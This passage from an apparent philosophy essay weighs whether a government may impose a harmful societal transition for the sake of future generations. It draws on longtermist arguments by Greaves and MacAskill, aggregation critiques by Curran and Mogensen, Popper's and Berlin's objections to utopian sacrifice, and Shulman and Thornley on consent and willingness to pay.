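In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that large enough stakes create a duty even if consequences are not all that matters. Their first premise is that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious side-constraint applies, and the prerogatives involved are comparatively minor. Their second is that today's most important decisions, mainly about how to spend money to do good and which career to choose, meet these conditions.

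They support the first premise by noting that people commonly object to Kant's claim that one may not lie even to save a friend's life. They add that in wartime people plausibly lose ordinary prerogatives, such as buying luxuries or living with their families.

The argument doesn't cover a transition that seriously harms people against their will, because a serious side-constraint then applies. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the guillotine would be justified even if the French Revolution helped to make the world more liberal and democratic. They find it much more plausible that nothing, or almost nothing, can override a constraint this serious than a less serious one. They also think that another option nearly always does about as much long-term good without the atrocity, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

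The claim about alternatives fits post-communist Russia, where a better safety net might have prevented many deaths without stopping the reforms. But it doesn't apply when the harmful route is the only one. Whether the harm is permissible then depends on how strong the constraint is, and even an almost absolute constraint may be too weak if the future is vast. Suppose killing one person is permissible only when it saves a million. If a trillion future lives are at stake, that rule would permit a million killings. Someone who believes in futures of that size and wants to rule out the guillotine may therefore need a constraint with no exceptions.

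Mogensen examines an earlier version of the argument and doubts that high stakes always create a duty, even where no constraint applies. Hiroko may have a blind child if her only alternative is to have no child, and she may have no child if her only alternative is to have a sighted one. He thinks anyone who says she may not have a blind child when she could have a sighted one must explain why that choice is different, and he finds no satisfactory explanation. If she may make this choice once, she may presumably make it every time she faces it. With enough repetitions, the total loss of welfare could be arbitrarily large, and she would still have no duty to wait.

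He explains this by distinguishing two roles of a reason, which can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong or require an act that would otherwise be optional. Someone may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a life at great personal risk, but they may also stay at home playing video games instead. The chance to save a life at such risk can therefore justify a great deal while requiring little. Mogensen explores the view that the same is true of creating happy people. The prospect of misery, however, can create a requirement, since a couple who knew that their child's life would be full of suffering would have a duty not to conceive.

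If this view is right, the happiness of later generations gives nobody a duty to start path B. It might still make starting path B permissible, because a reason that can justify breaking a promise may also justify imposing some hardship. The view leaves open how much hardship such a reason could justify.

Greaves and MacAskill use climate change to answer people who say that the welfare of such future people creates no duties. Governments clearly ought to limit climate change, but almost all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any policy to limit it affects who those people are. *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that duty isn't all that matters. Good people facing a choice with high stakes want to know what is most worth doing, not just the minimum required of them. That is a good answer for someone deciding what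 to do with their own money, but it helps a government less, because being willing to go beyond one's own duty doesn't give anyone the right to make other people go beyond theirs.

### Small gains for many people

The stakes can also be high because a very large number of people would each gain a small benefit. In a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we ought to rescue him no matter how many viewers there are.

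Mogensen argues that, with enough viewers, leaving Jones there would nonetheless be the better outcome. It would be better to spare a large group slightly milder pain than to spare Jones his, and better still to spare an even larger group still milder pain, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each outcome is better than the one before, then sparing the viewers that annoyance is better than sparing Jones his pain.

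Judgments about what people ought to do need not chain together in the same way. People ought to turn a runaway train away from five people even if it kills one person on another track. They ought to let the five die if the only way to save them is to push someone in front of the train, even though that person would survive with terrible injuries. But if they could save the five either by turning the train or by pushing, and the same person would be hit either way, it doesn't follow that they ought to turn the train and kill her rather than push her, since she would be better off injured than dead.

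In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses cases like Scanlon's to challenge policies meant to benefit the distant future. On the theories she considers, each person has a complaint against an option that makes them worse off, and the strength of the complaint depends on how much they stand to lose. Some of these theories only allow complaints to be compared one at a time. Others let complaints add up if each is strong enough compared with the strongest one on the other side. On theories of the second kind, the complaints of ten people facing paralysis could outweigh that of one person facing death, but the complaints of millions of passengers facing a late train could not. One argument for such limits is that nobody experiences the sum of the separate inconveniences.

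Curran's main example is Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay for a treatment that would almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a disaster killing all 100 million people in a country. On average, the research would save 50 lives. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, so each has a very weak claim to help compared with a patient who will otherwise die.

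The answer might change if we ask what will happen to somebody, instead of what each person can expect. Curran's earlier paper, *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), describes a choice between using five doses of medicine to cure Bernard, who is dying, and using them to vaccinate five people. Exactly one of the five will die without the vaccine, and nobody knows which. Each person's risk is only one in five, but the one who would die has a complaint as strong as Bernard's. This doesn't strengthen the case for Arthur's research, because the disaster would kill everyone or no one. The chance that the research saves anybody is still one in two million. Curran concludes that, from either perspective, future people generally have extremely weak claims to be helped by policies for the distant future.

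Greaves and MacAskill reply that such limits have implausible implications. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other particular person's prospects, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote. Yet in at least some cases like these, people clearly ought to act. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge, though, that nobody in their examples gives up a chance to save many identified people.

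Mogensen himself rejects the idea that saving one identified person always comes before small improvements in many people's chances, because it would mean treating one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save billions. This is a serious problem for theories based only on each person's prospects. A theory based on outcomes can support the vaccine, because some people will certainly die without it, and still support helping Arthur's patients over the research.

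For a harmful transition, much depends on what each later person gains. If path B kills people during the dip and makes everyone afterwards a tenth better off, the deaths may be too serious for any number of such gains to outweigh. If it frees later people from slavery or saves them from an early death, their claims are about as strong as the victims', and many of these theories allow later people's claims to be added together. A 60% chance of success would also give later people much stronger claims than Arthur's research gives anyone. But Curran sets the non-identity problem aside, and these claims depend on treating later people as if the transition could benefit them.

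### If every act does harm

People who oppose a transition because it does harm face a problem if they count its distant effects. MacAskill and Mogensen begin with someone driving to the supermarket for milk. The trip slightly delays other people, which changes who is born. Some of the people born because of the trip will cause fatal road accidents. Others will live in place of people who would have caused such accidents. Over time, one trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent thousands of others.

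They compare the trip to shaking a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. Whoever shakes it gets $1. If the total is below average, a life is saved, and otherwise somebody dies. On standard theories with constraints against harm, it is wrong to shake the box, because saving a life doesn't make up for killing someone. The trip to the supermarket looks like the same gamble on a much larger scale. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, a trip that causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 is as bad as causing 500 deaths and preventing none. Deaths that follow from staying at home count for less, because the person only allows them. These theories therefore seem to imply that everyone should do as little as possible.

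MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd. They reject several ways of avoiding it, such as ignoring effects that nobody can foresee or effects that pass through other people's choices. They think the most promising response is to act to improve the very long-run future, which commits people who believe in constraints to a very demanding duty to do good.

An objection to path B based on unforeseeable deaths in later centuries is therefore also an objection to going to the supermarket for milk. But the government can foresee the hardship of the first 20 years and may know roughly who will suffer. A constraint that covered only foreseeable harm would rule out imposing that hardship but allow the trip to the supermarket. MacAskill and Mogensen find it implausible to limit the constraint this way, but their own response also has an implication that people may find hard to believe.

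### Sacrificing the living to an ideal

The philosopher Karl Popper opposed large sacrifices for a planned ideal mainly because of the limits of human knowledge. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he contrasts piecemeal reform, which tackles evils one at a time, with attempts to rebuild a whole society according to a blueprint. People can agree that hunger is bad without agreeing on what a perfect society is. Rebuilding everything takes a long time and hurts many people, so the planners have to ignore or suppress complaints, including those that would show them what is going wrong. Their successors may also want a different ideal, in which case the early sacrifices achieve nothing.

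In a 1947 lecture, *Utopia and Violence*, Popper adds that every generation is transitional. If a government may sacrifice one generation because its hardships are only a stage on the way to something better, it may sacrifice the next for the same reason.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin rejects the ideal of a final, perfect society in which all good things fit together. He thinks values such as liberty and equality conflict, so people must choose between them. If such a society were possible, almost any sacrifice to reach it might seem justified. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he adds that the deaths are certain while the ideal society never appears, and that people who sacrifice others for it get used to doing so.

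Popper's point about complaints matters especially for path B, which was a much better gamble if people could find out early that it was failing and turn back. A government that silences its critics loses much of that advantage.

Refusing change also leaves people to suffer. The sociologist Barrington Moore, in *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), argued that the harms of going without a revolution have been at least as terrible as those of having one, but that historians tend to overlook them. Suppose an old regime causes 1,000 deaths a year, and a revolution would kill 15,000 people but prevent all those later deaths. After 15 years, the death toll would be lower with the revolution. The revolution still might not be the best option, because it might fail, or peaceful reform might end the deaths sooner.

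Popper accepted violent revolution against a tyranny that makes peaceful reform impossible, but only to establish a democracy in which people can reform without violence. Revolutionaries may therefore remove the tyrant by force, but may not then use force to rebuild the rest of society.

### Causing, allowing and consenting

The people a revolution kills are mostly not the ones the old regime would have killed. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the rising tide. The only route quick enough is a narrow path, and the driver would have to run over someone on it. Most people think the driver should stop, even though five will then die instead of one. A government may likewise have stronger reasons not to kill than to save others.

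The distinction between causing and allowing harm doesn't always favour the existing order. A government that fails to prevent a famine may only be allowing harm, but one that sends runaway serfs back to their lords is causing it. Ending serfdom could then mean that the government stops harming people, even if the reform leaves the lords worse off.

Consent can make it permissible to expose someone to a risk. The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can accept the danger and will enjoy the extra years if the operation succeeds. People on path B may not have consented, and nearly all those alive at the start lose even if the transition succeeds. Some might still volunteer for the sake of their grandchildren, but they can't consent for their neighbours. If 60% of adults vote for path B, the other 40% and all the children also have to live through it.

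Compensation could make more people willing to agree to a harmful transition. But nobody can compensate the dead, and the later gains arrive too late for many survivors. A country can compensate survivors sooner by borrowing abroad and repaying the debt out of those gains, as Poland could after communism. This doesn't work if the transition makes the whole world poorer at once, because there is no outside lender.

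Welcoming a result afterwards is different from having agreed to the harm. A historian can be glad that wages rose after the Black Death without thinking that anyone would have had a right to spread the plague. The approval of later generations is weak evidence that a transition was an improvement, because most of them would not exist without it and so have a personal reason to be glad it happened. The people who would have been born on path A would have had the same reason to be glad if it had not happened.

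### Who may decide?

Even ordinary taxes fall on people who voted against them, so a government that needed everyone's consent could do almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose basing policy on what citizens are willing to pay for. They contrast this with a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad. To reduce the risk of extinction slightly, such a policy might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for isolated colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. A government that tried this would lose most citizens' support.

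Shulman and Thornley argue that people's own interests already justify much more protection. Using Ord's estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the more extreme policy, because each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then ends civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the first chance reduces the total by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the second as well reduces it by only another 0.25.

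Citizens may also be willing to pay for things that mainly help later generations. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could live and later rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should try to persuade people to pay more, but commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens support. They give two reasons. Longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and people who fear that longtermists would impose heavy burdens on them may keep longtermists out of politics altogether.

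Suppose the citizens in the invented example would accept living 10% below path A's level for 40 years, but nothing worse, for the sake of later generations. The government could then follow path C, the gradual reform, but not path B, even if B had the higher expected value.

Shulman and Thornley designed their rule for cases where protective spending mostly benefits the people who pay for it. The rule offers less protection when a majority wants a transition that mainly harms a minority. Rich people can pay more than poor people for something both want equally, so relying on willingness to pay can give the poor too little influence. A government might therefore also need the support of the groups that would suffer most. The citizens of one country also cannot authorise harm to people in another.

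Future people have no say either, so citizens could refuse even a small sacrifice that would spare later generations a great deal of suffering. Shulman and Thornley hope that persuasion will help, and cite a survey about human extinction. Without further prompting, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed almost everyone. The figure was 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer this way, while path B would reduce their welfare by 40% for 20 years.
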